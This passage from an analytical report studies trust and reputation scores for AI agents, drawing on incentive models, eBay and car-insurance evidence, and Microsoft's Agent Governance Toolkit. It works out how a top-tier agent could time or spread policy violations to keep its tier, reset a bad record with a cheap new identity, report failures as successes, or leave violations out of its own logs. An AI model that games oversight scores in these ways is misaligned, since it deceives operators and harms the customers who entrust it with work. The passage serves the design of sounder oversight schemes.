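The main objection to the selection-only view is that it may apply only to agents that have little memory and manage nothing of their own. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can learn what penalty followed its last violation. It has more to gain by cheating if it controls a budget, but it also risks damaging its score if it has a lasting account. An owner can also motivate the agent simply by telling it to maximize the account's long-run profit, and most of the experiments gave agents similar instructions.

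Zhu and colleagues provide the best support for this reply, because the reasoning models they tested followed the incentives more closely than the chat models did. Many of the models in these experiments have since been replaced by more capable ones, which may be even better at working out what a good reputation is worth.

But memory alone may not be enough. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' marketplace could read their current ratings and their own notes from earlier rounds, yet a falling rating barely changed what they claimed. They had to connect the lower rating with their false claims, and most did so only after a note pointed out the connection.

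It is therefore risky to design a scheme around the agents in use today. An operator might find that a small penalty does no harm because the current agents ignore their scores. After an upgrade to the underlying model, the new agents might read the same rules and work out how many violations they can commit without serious loss.

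## What an agent at the top can gain, and whether it is caught

Most of the ladder examples fix the gain from a violation at 2, whatever the agent's score. In practice, a customer may hand a highly rated agent more money and check its work less often. If so, the gain from a violation rises and the chance of detection falls as the agent reaches the top.

### What customers put in the agent's hands

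Gatta and colleagues model an agent that handles other people's money or tasks for a fee. They describe its standing with two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level is the average of its ratings, with recent ones counting more. The maturity of the record measures how much evidence supports that average. Perfect ratings from three customers give the same level as perfect ratings from three thousand, but much less maturity. Together, these numbers determine the entrusted volume, the value that customers entrust to the agent each period.

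An honest agent keeps a fixed fee on each unit of volume. A dishonest one can keep a larger part of each unit, called the extractable share, for instance by taking payment and delivering nothing. It then restarts from a low standing and pays the reset cost of setting up again and winning back customers.

In the paper's numerical examples, the fee is 6% of volume, the extractable share is 70% and the reset cost is 0.05. Volume is the square root of level times maturity, so it can't exceed 1. The table uses these figures for three agents with a discount factor of 0.95 and leaves out the cost of effort.

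| Reputation level | Maturity | Volume | Immediate gain from cheating | Present value of later honest fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 1.14 |

The first agent has a perfect rating but almost no record, so customers trust it with little and it has little to steal. The third has the most to gain from cheating and the most to lose. Critics of ceilings and people who rely on fear of loss each consider only one of the last two columns.

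### When honesty wins

The comparison is simplest when standing changes very slowly. An honest agent then stays near its present volume, and a cheat that restarts near the bottom can't climb back soon enough for it to matter. Each extra unit of volume adds the extractable share, $\theta$, to the payoff from cheating. It adds $f/(1-\delta)$ to the value of staying honest, where $f$ is the fee and $\delta$ the discount factor. A better reputation therefore makes cheating more attractive if

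$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\delta}$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.2, well above 0.7, so the agent is honest at every standing and a better reputation strengthens its incentive to be honest. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.6, which is below 0.7, so a better reputation weakens that incentive. At a volume of 0.3, honesty is worth 0.18 and cheating 0.165, but at full volume honesty is worth 0.60 and cheating 0.655. The agent is honest until its volume reaches about 0.45, and then it cheats.

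An operator who watched this agent only while its rating was rising would see only honest behavior. The arithmetic suggests limiting the volume. If customers never entrusted the agent with more than 0.44, it would stay honest however high its rating rose. *AgentValve* (2026), a payment-authorization system for AI markets, is motivated by a related concern that a reputation score alone does not limit how much a buyer can lose.

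The limit works here only because the reset cost is fixed, so it deters small thefts more than large ones. Without a reset cost, this agent would cheat at any volume.

How well these results apply to real agents depends on the extractable share and on how fast scores move. The 70% figure is illustrative and suits an agent that holds customers' funds better than one that writes reports. Gatta and colleagues solve the full model by computer and find that the slow-moving formula is accurate when each new rating has a weight of 0.001. As the weight rises toward 0.2, the formula becomes less accurate, and a better reputation can make cheating more attractive at some standings and less attractive at others. The moving average with $\alpha = 0.9$ gives each new outcome a weight of 0.1, so the formula is only a rough guide to schemes like that. The computed solutions still support the general point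 about patience, because cheating is usually profitable at fewer standings when the discount factor is higher.

An agent that never steals may still put in less effort. In a version of the model where agents are always honest, effort falls as reputation rises, because each further improvement attracts less extra business. Effort rises as the record matures, because a good rating then attracts more business. Critics of ceilings would expect effort to fall as reputation rises, although the decline begins well before the agent reaches the maximum.

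### Keeping the old name or taking a new one

After cheating, an agent can keep its damaged name or start again under a new one. Suppose an agent at the very top steals from its customers and gets the worst rating, which has a weight of 0.1. Its level falls from 1 to 0.9 and its maturity stays at 1, so its volume drops by about 5%. If it stole in every period and paid no reset cost, it would collect about 7.1 in present value at a discount factor of 0.95, compared with at most 1.2 for an honest agent.

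If the theft forces the agent to take a new name, its volume drops from 1 to 0.01. Gatta and colleagues find that a forced restart generally leaves fewer standings at which an agent gains by cheating than a rule that lets it keep part of its reputation. But agents in open markets can often choose whether to change names, and they will keep the old one as long as it is worth more than a new one. A scheme therefore needs both a heavy penalty on the old name and a poor start for new ones.

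Suppose a new identity on the ladder is free and starts at a score of 5. An agent at 10 that receives a ten-step penalty registers again, so it loses 11.8 instead of 37.2. If the scheme detects 10% of violations, the expected loss is 1.2, and no penalty within the scheme can deter a gain of 2. Starting newcomers at 0, as in Dellarocas's auctions, would restore the full penalty, but each honest newcomer would lose about 28 in discounted benefits on the way up. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) treats such a burden as unavoidable where new names are easy to get.

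New names are very cheap on some public registries for AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reviews on blockchains. By mid-May 2026, the three blockchains in the study held about 173,000 registrations. Only 3% to 15% of these, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed a service.

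Anyone can post a review there without having dealt with the agent, although owners can't review their own agents from the same account. Posting a review cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated fake accounts. On two of the three blockchains, removing their reviews left more than three-quarters of rated agents with no reviews. An agent that can buy a mature-looking record for a few dollars has a low reset cost, whatever the official penalty.

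*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends linking every agent to a responsible person, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. This would make it harder for an owner to escape a bad record by registering again, and it would expose the scheme in the paper's example, where one agent registers many identities that vouch for one another.

A stable name can still mislead because the agent behind it may change. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), classical reputation methods assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address the replacement of an agent's code. An owner could earn a top score with one model and then switch to another. The owner could also sell the name, since ERC-8004 identities are transferable.

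A trust score's two purposes, sorting agents and encouraging good behavior, conflict when the model is upgraded. For sorting, the score should restart when the model changes, because the old record describes a different system. But an owner who expects to lose the score at the next upgrade has little reason to protect it in the weeks before. One possible solution is to keep a record for the owner, which carries over through upgrades, and a separate record for the model, which restarts at each upgrade.

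### What a stake deters and what it costs

A stake is a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. It can deter an agent that has no future in the market, as it did in Lei and colleagues' simulated market. Gatta and colleagues set an agent's stake as a share of the volume entrusted to it, so the stake grows with the amount the agent could steal.

The earlier agent with a discount factor of 0.9 steals once its volume passes 0.45. If each unit of stake costs it 0.03 per period, because it could have used the money elsewhere, a stake of about 8% of volume is enough to keep it honest even at the top. An agent that cared only about the present period would need a stake of 61% of volume. Future fees therefore provide most of the deterrence, and the stake only has to cover the rest.

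*AME* (2026), a framework for crediting contributors in generative AI markets, extends this trade-off to violations that may go unnoticed. The larger the expected loss of reputation, the smaller the stake needed. On the ladder, if an agent caught cheating loses a stake $S$ at once as well as future benefits worth $L$, the smallest stake that deters a temptation $T$ is

$$S = \frac{T}{p} - L$$

With a gain of 2 and a 50% chance of detection, an agent at 10 needs a stake of 3.1 under the one-step penalty, 1.4 under the two-step penalty, and none under the three-step penalty.

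An honest agent never loses its stake, but it still pays to keep it tied up. In the example with an 8% stake, this cost is about 4% of the agent's fee in every period. If tying up one unit costs 0.05 per period and the discount factor is 0.975, an honest agent loses 2 in present value for each unit it keeps on deposit, while a cheat loses that unit once. In that case, a larger stake makes cheating relatively more attractive at high volumes. Gatta and colleagues show that this effect never turns an honest agent into a cheat when standing changes very slowly, provided that tying up a unit of stake costs less than the fee on a unit of volume. They leave open what happens when the stake costs so much that honest work is no longer profitable.

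They also find that a larger stake leads agents that stay honest to put in less effort, because it makes additional business less profitable. They advise using the smallest stake that deters cheating, and holding it in assets that have few other uses or that earn a return while locked up.

### Violations that never reach the record

In this model, cheating always has consequences. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that disappears with a customer's money, but less so for one that pads a bill or invents a figure in a report. If some violations go unnoticed, even the patient agent with a discount factor of 0.95 may cheat. It stays honest only if at least 54% of violations are detected at full volume, or at least 42% at a volume of 0.1.

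Unnoticed violations also inflate the score. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's phone market, the record contains every honest admission but only the lies that buyers detect. Suppose a seller has 100 bad phones. It admits the fault in 50 and lies about the other 50, and buyers detect 30% of the lies. The record then contains 50 admissions and 15 lies, so the score settles near 50/65, or 0.77, although the seller was honest only half the time.

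Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of bad phones that a seller lies about, $u$, gives the score it settles at:

$$\frac{1-u}{1-u+\gamma u}$$

Here $\gamma$ is again the share of lies that buyers detect. The score is at least as high as the true honesty rate, $1-u$. The two are equal only if detection is perfect or the seller always or never lies. The proportion of good phones affects how quickly the score settles but not the value it settles at, because the seller has nothing to lie about when a phone is good.

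At 30% detection, the gap between the score and the true rate can be as large as 0.29. The gap is narrower near the top, but the score there understates the seller's lying by a larger proportion. A seller that lies about 5% of its bad phones has a score of 0.984, which suggests that it lies about only 1.6% of them. When lies are rare, the score reflects only about 30% of them.

Some lies are discovered only if a buyer relies on them. Arcaklioglu and Eksin therefore test a version in which buyers can detect a lie only after a purchase, and find that the seller's sales rise by 7% to 14%. Similarly, an agent's false statement in a report that nobody uses is unlikely to affect the agent's score.

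### Why holding one level beats a cycle

A seller could exploit its score by building it up honestly, lying until it falls, and starting again. Sellers do something like this in Liu and Skrzypacz's market with short records. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that in their market, when the score adjusts slowly and buyers take it at face value, no policy, including this one, earns more in the long run than holding the score at the best single level.

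A seller can't make more sales by cycling its score up and down than by holding it at the best level, because an extra lie at a given score brings the same expected increase in sales, and the same expected fall in the score, in either direction. The extra sales it makes while letting its score fall from 0.95 to 0.5 therefore equal the sales it must give up to climb back. These amounts cancel over a full cycle, so its sales rate is an average of the rates it could have had by holding its score at each level along the way. In the paper's main example, a seller makes a sale in 42% of periods if it holds its score at 0.77, 39% at 0.5 and 36% at 0.95, so an average over that range can't exceed 42%.

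A single descent is different because the seller doesn't have to climb back. In simulations where each recorded event moves the score 5% of the way toward 0 or 1, a seller that starts at 0.95 makes about seven extra sales while its score falls to the best level. This bonus is too small to affect a long-run average, but it could matter a lot to an agent that expects to leave soon. Agents that start at the top, like the newly admitted tools in the cross-vendor proposal, can get it without first earning a high score.

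The proof assumes that a seller loses nothing by switching between honesty and lying. If each switch loses it 0.02 sales or more, a seller that can only be fully honest or fully dishonest does better by letting its score swing across a range of at least 0.1. A seller that can mix honesty and lying at a steady rate never has to switch, so it avoids this loss.

Cycles also return when demand is seasonal. When demand swings 50% above and below its average every 200 periods, a seller gains 5.4% by building up its score while demand rises and using it up around the peak. The gain falls to 1.3% when the season lasts 400 periods and is negligible at 1,000. The score peaks a quarter of a season before demand does. If an agent's workload has predictable peaks, such as the end of a financial year, the riskiest time to relax checks may be just after an especially good run of conduct.

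At a score of 0.95, with the same 5% adjustment, an honest admission adds 0.0025 and a detected lie takes away 0.0475, so the seller needs about 19 admissions to make up for each detected lie. A very high score is therefore hard to keep, and a seller that cares only about sales will usually let it fall to a lower level and lie at a steady rate. Staying at 1 is its best choice only if a bad phone harms buyers at least $1/\gamma$ times as much as a good one benefits them, which is 10 times at 10% detection and 1.1 times at 90%. An agent that stays close to 1 may have no wish to profit from lies, may face buyers who would be harmed this much by a bad phone, or may be lying in ways that hardly anyone detects. An operator can't tell which from the score alone.

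Arcaklioglu and Eksin's seller keeps misleading buyers slightly and indefinitely, while the impatient agent in Gatta and colleagues' model waits and then takes everything. They behave differently mainly because of how much each can gain from one violation. A lie about a phone gains the seller at most one sale, whatever its score, but a theft gains the agent a share of everything customers have entrusted to it, and customers entrust more to an agent with higher standing. Limits on volume and stakes are therefore better suited to theft, and more frequent checks to lies about individual sales.

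### When trusted agents face fewer checks

Many proposals, including *Intelligent AI Delegation* and the KavachOS guidance, reduce oversight as trust rises. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to penalties. It proposes a network that audits the reasoning of AI systems, in which human auditors put down stakes. Auditors with better reputations are less likely to lose part of their stake for a wrong vote, so the expected penalty is weakest for those at the top.

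The loss after a recorded violation must be at least $T/p$, so the effects of changes in temptation and detection multiply. The table shows this for an agent at 10 on the ladder with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Gain from a violation | Detection probability | Loss needed to deter it | Smallest penalty in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 25% | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 50% | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 25% | 16 | 6 |

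Halving the detection probability doubles the loss needed, from 4 to 8. A fine would have to double, while a penalty on the ladder needs only one extra step. If promotion to the top both doubles what the agent can gain and halves the checks, the loss has to quadruple, and a three-step penalty that was enough before promotion no longer is.

Fewer checks can also raise the score of an agent that ignores its score. If an agent misreports 5% of its failures and operators detect 30% of these false reports, its score settles at 0.984 under Arcaklioglu and Eksin's formula. If promotion reduces detection to 10%, the score rises to 0.995, although the agent behaves as before. An operator who relaxes checks when the score is high will then see the score rise further, and may take this as a reason to relax them even more.

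An operator who wants to deter violations has to set the rate of checks by what the agent could gain. Under a three-step penalty, doubling what an agent at 10 can gain, from 2 to 4, raises the detection probability needed from 40% to 79%. There is a good case for checking proven agents less often, since review takes time and most of what they do is probably fine. But an operator who gives them more valuable work may have to check them more closely, which uses up much of the time that fewer checks would save.

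## Evidence from sellers, drivers and online contributors

People have lived with capped scores for decades. Car insurers stop increasing a careful driver's discount at some point, and an eBay seller cannot have more than 100% positive feedback. Insurance and eBay records can show whether people become less careful once they reach the maximum. However, those who keep a good record there may still be trying hard, may be people who would behave well under any rules, or may have been lucky.

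### Sellers with clean records

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked eBay sellers over time. After a seller's first negative rating, its sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week. Later negative ratings reduced sales much less and arrived 25% faster than the first.

Cabral and Hortacsu's explanation is that sellers with a blemished record take less care because they have less to protect. Dellarocas's auction model similarly predicts that sellers are most careful while their records are clean. If this explanation is right, the eBay data support the view that fear of losing a top score is enough to keep sellers careful.

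The complaints could also come faster because buyers are more willing to criticize a seller once someone else has. To check this, the researchers had a student compare the wording of sellers' first and second negative comments without knowing which came first. The student judged the second comment nastier 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is evidence against that explanation, though buyers can become quicker to complain without becoming nastier. A problem in the seller's business, such as a bad supplier, could also cause both the fall in sales and a run of complaints.

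Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. They may have cheated because they were about to leave, as Fan and colleagues predict, but a bad spell may equally have driven them out.

eBay also gives a badge to sellers who meet its standards, and it takes the badge away from those who stop meeting them. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018), in *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, studied what happened across many parts of the site when eBay made the badge harder to get. Overall quality rose slightly. Part of the change came from new sellers, whose quality varied more than before, but some existing sellers also improved their service to keep the badge. Only the existing sellers' response is evidence about effort.

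A seller that comfortably met the old standard had built up a margin above it, and the stricter standard reduced that margin. The existing sellers' response is therefore consistent with the case for limiting how large a margin a score can hold, although it does not show how many of them had been relying on their margin instead of making an effort.

Another change made the badge depend more on things eBay could measure itself, such as late shipping and unresolved claims. According to the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), sellers improved on the measures that counted toward the badge, particularly when they were close to a cutoff. This is the behavior to expect from an agent that cares about its tier and not its exact score, because one more late parcel matters much more to a seller at the cutoff than to one far above it.

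### When nearly everyone is at the top

A top score means little in many marketplaces because so many sellers have one. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) reports that the median eBay seller has 100% positive ratings and that even a seller at the tenth percentile has 98.21%. Feedback scores had also risen sharply in the large online labor market it examines. Some of the rise came from more satisfied employers, but the paper attributes at least 35–45% of it to employers applying lower standards. A later version, *Reputation Inflation* (2022), finds that ratings also became substantially more positive over time in five marketplaces.

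A change on the labor market suggests why standards fell. The site introduced a new kind of feedback that was private at first, and employers were candid. When it made this feedback public, the scores began to inflate. Filippas and colleagues argue that people do not like to harm the person they are rating, so they leave better ratings than they think the work deserves.

These studies provide little evidence on whether workers at the ceiling made less effort, because raters caused much of the crowding at the top. They do show a drawback of heavy penalties. If a bad rating does more damage, raters may become less willing to give one, which lowers the detection probability. On the ladder with a discount factor of 0.9, raising the penalty from three steps to five increases the loss from a recorded violation from 5.05 to 11.83. But if the harsher penalty makes raters less than about 43% as likely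 to record a violation as before, the deterrent gets weaker.

### How no-claims discounts reach a floor

Car insurance is a closer match to the ladder, because insurers fix in advance how each accident will change a driver's premium. In France, insurers multiply a reference premium by a personal coefficient. *Bonus-malus in automobile insurance*, on the French government's information site Service-Public, explains that this coefficient falls by 5% after a year without a claim for which the driver is liable and rises by 25% after an accident that is entirely the driver's fault. It cannot go below 0.50, which limits the reward for good driving.

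Drivers who have been at 0.50 for three years can also have one at-fault accident without their coefficient rising. The insurer Leocare calls this a "joker" in its customer guide, *Comment calculer mon coefficient Bonus Malus pour mon contrat Auto ?* The accident does reset the count of years to zero, according to *Coefficient de Réduction Majoration* (2020), a guide to the scheme by the consumer association UFC-Que Choisir. Another accident in the next three years would bring the normal increase.

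Without the waiver, an accident at 0.50 would raise the coefficient to about 0.62, and the extra premiums over the following years would total roughly 0.3 of the reference premium. With the waiver, the driver loses only the protection against another accident. If the chance of an at-fault accident is 5% a year, that protection is worth about 14% of 0.3, or 0.04. The waiver therefore removes most of the penalty.

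*Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data* (Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet, 2003) uses French claims to test whether such incentives affect drivers. ("Moral hazard" means taking less care because someone else bears the cost.) Under the French rules, each claim makes the next one more expensive, because the 25% increase applies to a higher premium. Drivers who respond to this should have fewer claims after a first one. A simple comparison would hide the effect, because drivers who have already had an accident are worse on average, so the study separates the incentive's effect from differences between drivers. It finds no evidence that drivers responded.

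This supports the view that scores sort people without motivating them, but less strongly than it first appears to. Accidents are rare, and later work by some of the same researchers found that simple tests of this kind often miss a real effect when events are rare.

### Dutch drivers with claims to spare

The Dutch car insurance scheme of the 1990s allows a sharper test. In *Better Safe than Sorry?*, Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil (2008) studied 123,169 contracts at one insurer, with 23,396 at-fault claims. The scheme had 20 classes. Drivers moved up one class after each year without a claim and fell several classes after a claim. Everyone in classes 14 to 20 paid 25% of the base premium, so a driver in class 20 could fall six classes and still pay the same rate. More than a quarter of drivers were in class 20.

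For drivers near the top, a first claim in a year therefore had only a small effect on the premium, but a second would at least double it. Drivers in the lowest classes faced the opposite pattern, with a second claim adding little to the premium after the first. If drivers respond to these financial incentives, those near the top should take more care after a first claim, and those near the bottom should take less. An accident might also frighten drivers or teach them a lesson, but that should make them more careful in every class.

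Abbring and colleagues calculated what a claim would cost each driver at each moment and found that claims became less frequent as this cost rose. The effect was statistically significant at all the usual levels. Simpler comparisons of when first and second claims occurred gave mixed and imprecise results, because only 278 contracts had two or more claims in their first full year.

Drivers can file fewer claims without driving more safely. Dutch drivers could withdraw a claim within six months and pay for the damage themselves to keep their discount. They withdrew about 7% of at-fault claims. Withdrawals were most common in the middle discount classes, where a first claim raised the premium most, and less common at the bottom and top. Near the top, second claims also tended to be larger than first ones, possibly because drivers stopped reporting small losses once a first claim had used up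 their protection against a higher premium.

Near the top, banked credit thus weakened drivers' reason to avoid a first claim, as critics of large reserves would expect, but it also made drivers more willing to report one.

### Effort and selection in the best class

The most direct evidence about people who have reached the top of a capped scale comes from Portuguese drivers. Jeziorski, Krasnokutskaya and Ceccarini (2016), in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in a Dynamic Model of Auto Insurance*, used a major insurer's records for 2004–2010, with 12,576 yearly observations of drivers who had been with the company since they got their licenses. The insurer had 18 classes, with class 1 the best. New drivers started in class 10, moved down one class after each year without a claim, and moved up three for each claim. About 70% of the observations were in class 1.

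Under the scheme's price list, one claim in class 1 raises later premiums by a total of 0.15 of the base premium if the driver has no more claims. The same claim in class 10 raises them by 2.8 times the base premium, because it sets back a driver who still has years left to climb. The ratio is about 19 to 1, similar to the gap between cheating at 5 and at 10 on the one-step ladder.

In Jeziorski and colleagues' study, the insurer's agents gave customers discounts of up to 25%, apparently at random and mostly to meet sales targets. A discount shrinks every increase in the premium, which weakens the financial incentive to avoid accidents. Drivers with larger discounts changed their accident rates less from one class to another, which suggests that drivers were responding to money and not just to the memory of an accident.

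The researchers then estimated a model of how much care each driver takes and used it to separate effort from selection. The table gives their estimates of yearly at-fault accident rates for drivers of inexpensive cars. One column shows the rates if the insurer assigned drivers to classes at random, so that only incentives differed. The other shows the rates among drivers who reach each class through their own records over 40 years.

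| Class | Premium as a share of base | Accident rate, random assignment | Accident rate, drivers who get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.076 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| 13 | 130% | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| 15 | 180% | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| 18 | 400% | 0.066 | 0.082 |

The same drivers would have about 15% more accidents in class 1, which has the best discount, than in class 10, because they would have less reason to be careful. But the drivers who actually reach class 1 are more careful to begin with, and the two effects almost cancel. An insurer that compared accident rates would see 0.063 in class 1 and 0.064 in class 10, and might conclude that the best discount had no effect on how carefully people drove.

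Critics of ceilings are therefore right about the direction of the effect here. The estimate depends on a model that assumes drivers can adjust their risk, even if only very slightly, and it averages over drivers who differ a great deal.

Even after 40 years, a driver's class explains less than 5% of the differences in how hard drivers find it to be careful and how much they dislike risk. Accidents are so rare that luck moves many people between classes. Jeziorski and colleagues conclude that the scheme is much better at encouraging care than at telling drivers apart, the opposite of the selection-only view.

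Drivers at the bottom of the table can escape a bad record. A Portuguese driver who changes insurers without showing a claims history goes into class 16, so no one has to stay in a worse class for long. Under random assignment, the accident rate rises from 0.037 in class 15 to 0.066 in class 18, even though drivers in class 18 pay the most. The penalty stops working there because drivers can escape it, just as an agent can if it can easily get a new identity.

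Ceccarini (2007), in *Does Experience Rating Matter in Reducing Accident Probabilities?*, studied about 8,800 policyholders at an Italian insurer and also found fewer accidents in the premium classes where a claim was more expensive, after allowing for differences between drivers. A claim raised the next premium by 1% of the base premium in the best class and by 46% in class 13, a much worse one. But no driver in the sample ever reached either of the two best classes, and the analysis combined the 26 classes into six groups, so it cannot show what happens at the ceiling.

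Penalty points work somewhat differently, because a driver with a clean record gains nothing and loses the license only after reaching a limit. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues (2011) found that drivers in Quebec became more careful as their points accumulated and suspension came closer. Drivers with no points have the most room for mistakes, like the contractors with clean records in the black-mark model. When the province's public insurer began charging drivers for their points in 1992, giving them a reason to avoid even the first few, traffic violations fell by 15%.

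### Badges that cannot be lost

Online contributors often earn a permanent status. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, awards badges for activities such as casting a certain number of votes. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) compared users' activity in the days before and after they earned a badge. As users approached a badge, they did more of the activity that counted toward it. After earning it, they quickly returned to roughly their earlier level.

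Some of that peak could appear even if nobody cared about badges. A user who earns a voting badge today must have been voting recently, so lining up users by award date picks out busy periods. But the increase was concentrated in the activities that counted toward the badge, which a general burst of enthusiasm would not explain.

The drop in voting after Stack Overflow users earn a badge is the clearest decline after reaching a goal in the evidence here, but it does not generalize to all ceilings. Users keep the badge even if they stop voting, so their continuation value is the same whether they carry on or not. An eBay seller can lose its badge if its service gets worse, and some sellers worked harder to keep theirs. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to the Stack Overflow badge would be a permission that nobody ever withdraws, whatever the agent does with it.

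The Stack Overflow users also stopped doing extra work and did not start doing harm. Their return to normal shows that the badge had led them to do more for a while, but it is poor evidence that people would start cheating after earning a permanent status.

### From people to software agents

The structure of the penalties applies to software agents better than the size of drivers' responses does. A waiver after three clean years, or a top tier that spans six classes, reduces the loss from a first violation in the same way for a driver or a software agent. But a study of drivers cannot show whether the agent cares about that loss.

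Drivers have strong reasons besides their insurance class to avoid accidents. In Jeziorski and colleagues' model, each accident costs the driver €500 in injury, inconvenience and distress, and most of the drivers also had to pay for repairs to their own cars. The extra premiums after a claim in class 1 come to only about €80. This may be why a 19-fold difference in the penalty between classes 10 and 1 changes accident rates by only about 15%. An agent that loses nothing from a violation except its score has no such other reasons, so if it weighs incentives at all, it might respond to the size of the penalty much more strongly than drivers do.

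The average response of drivers may also be a poor guide to AI systems, because thousands of copies of one language model with the same instructions may all ignore a small penalty or all start to exploit it. Drivers, by contrast, differ in how much they care about money and risk, so a weaker penalty makes some of them a little less careful.

Ceccarini also found that drivers who had recently had an accident were less likely to have another, even after allowing for their insurance class. They may have been shaken by the accident or learned from it, but a past mistake would not affect an agent without memory in this way.

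Sorting should be easier with agents than with drivers. The average Portuguese driver had 0.037 claims a year for damage to others, or about one every 27 years. An agent that completes 1,000 tasks a week and breaks a rule in 1% of them commits ten violations a week. If the operator detects a reasonable share of these, it could learn more about the agent from a few weeks of records than an insurer learns about a driver from decades of claims, provided that the cap does not give better and worse agents the same score.

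The Dutch withdrawals may be the most useful warning for operators. Drivers hid losses when reporting them was expensive, and they could do so because the insurer relied on their reports. Many agents similarly write their own logs and summaries. If a scheme depends on those reports, a heavier penalty may lead an agent that acts to protect its score to leave violations out, which will raise the score without improving the agent's conduct.

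## How published trust tiers for AI agents treat a violation at the top

French and Dutch car insurers have allowed their best customers an accident without raising their premiums. Several published schemes for AI agents treat their best agents in much the same way. The documentation for these schemes gives the penalties and tier boundaries, so anyone can work out what a top-tier agent would lose by a violation. It shows what the designers intended, but not how many operators follow the rules or whether agents behave better under them.

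### Six violations in Microsoft's calibration guide

In April 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that checks what AI agents are about to do and can stop them. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a trust score from 0 to 1,000 with five tiers, the top one starting at 900.

Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* defines the score as a weighted average of four components, each from 0 to 1,000. Compliance with policies has a weight of 0.35, task success and normal behavior have 0.25 each, and identity (such as valid credentials) has 0.15. Each policy violation takes 50 points off the compliance component, which lowers the total by 17.5 (0.35 × 50). Counting only this penalty, an agent that starts at 1,000 has 912.5 points after five violations and leaves the top tier at the sixth, with 895. The compliance component also depends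 on the share of recent actions that followed policy, but with 1,000 actions on record, each violation lowers the total by only about another 0.35 points through that share.

The first five violations may still have consequences for the agent, depending on the operator's settings. The guide's conservative settings require a score of 950 for administrative operations, so an agent that starts with a perfect score loses access to them at its third violation. The moderate settings require 900, and the permissive ones require 800, which the agent falls below only at its twelfth violation. Even one violation can affect delegation. A new agent created by a trusted one starts with 70% of its creator's score. If the creator has a perfect score, the new agent starts with 700, exactly enough for the second tier. After the creator's first violation, a new agent would start with only 688, too low for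 that tier.

An occasional violation has little consequence for an agent that does not delegate. The score rises by 10 points a day while the agent complies, which makes up for one violation in two days. Under the moderate settings, an agent could commit three violations every Monday, fall to 947.5, and be back at 1,000 by the next Monday without ever losing a permission.

The sixth violation in quick succession is more serious because the agent loses the top tier for at least seven days, the minimum observation period the guide requires before any promotion. Suppose the top tier is worth 1 more per day than the tier below, and the discount factor is 0.9 per day. Seven days below the top tier then lowers the agent's discounted total by about 4.7. If the software records every violation, an agent with a score of 912.5 should resist any violation that would gain it less than that, while an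 agent at 1,000 that plans only one violation has no reason to resist.

The compliance component can't fall below zero, so policy violations can take off at most 350 points. An agent that constantly violates policy but scores perfectly on every other component keeps a score of 650. Under the moderate settings, it can still write data and send email.

The guide also penalizes honest failure more than rule-breaking. An agent loses 25 points for a failed task, and failures on production tasks count triple, which would make the loss 75. An agent that can finish a production task only by breaking a rule loses fewer points by breaking it than by giving up. It would also gain by reporting a failure as a success.

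### Five in a row in the tutorial

Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for the same toolkit, uses a different formula. It scores agents on five dimensions, and each dimension is a moving average that gives the latest event a weight of 0.1. Policy compliance makes up 0.25 of the total. A first violation lowers a perfect compliance score by a tenth, which takes 25 points off the total. Further violations take off slightly less each time, and after $n$ in a row the total is

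$$1000 - 250\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

This gives a score of 914.0 after four violations and 897.6 after five, so an agent that starts with a perfect score loses the top tier only after five violations in a row. One clean task then raises its score to 907.9. The tutorial mentions no waiting period, so the agent would return to the top tier immediately.

An agent that spreads out its violations may never lose the top tier. If it breaks a policy only in every third task, its score eventually cycles between about 908 and 925. Even an agent that breaks a policy in every task keeps 750 points, enough for the second tier, if its scores on the other dimensions are perfect.

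The tutorial penalizes a violation slightly more than a failed task, which takes off 20 points. The tutorial and the calibration guide differ on the lower tiers too. The "standard" tier starts at 400 in the tutorial, but at 500 in the guide and in Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification for the toolkit's trust component.

The software can differ from both. Microsoft's Rust version uses the tutorial's moving average but gives equal weight to every dimension that has records. If only compliance has records, the first violation at the top takes off 100 points, and the agent loses its tier at the second violation in a row. If all five dimensions have records, the first violation takes off 20 points, and the agent loses its tier at the seventh in a row.

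A newer draft, Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), adds a penalty of up to 100 points, depending on the violation's severity. The most severe violation takes an agent with a perfect score to exactly 900, which is still in the top tier. Each positive signal adds 5 points, so 20 of them restore the lost points. Other agents that have dealt with the offender also lose points, up to 15 for a close partner. An honest agent with a perfect score would drop out of the top tier after a close partner committed seven violations of the greatest severity, unless it earned the points back in between.

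### Idle agents and quarantined agents

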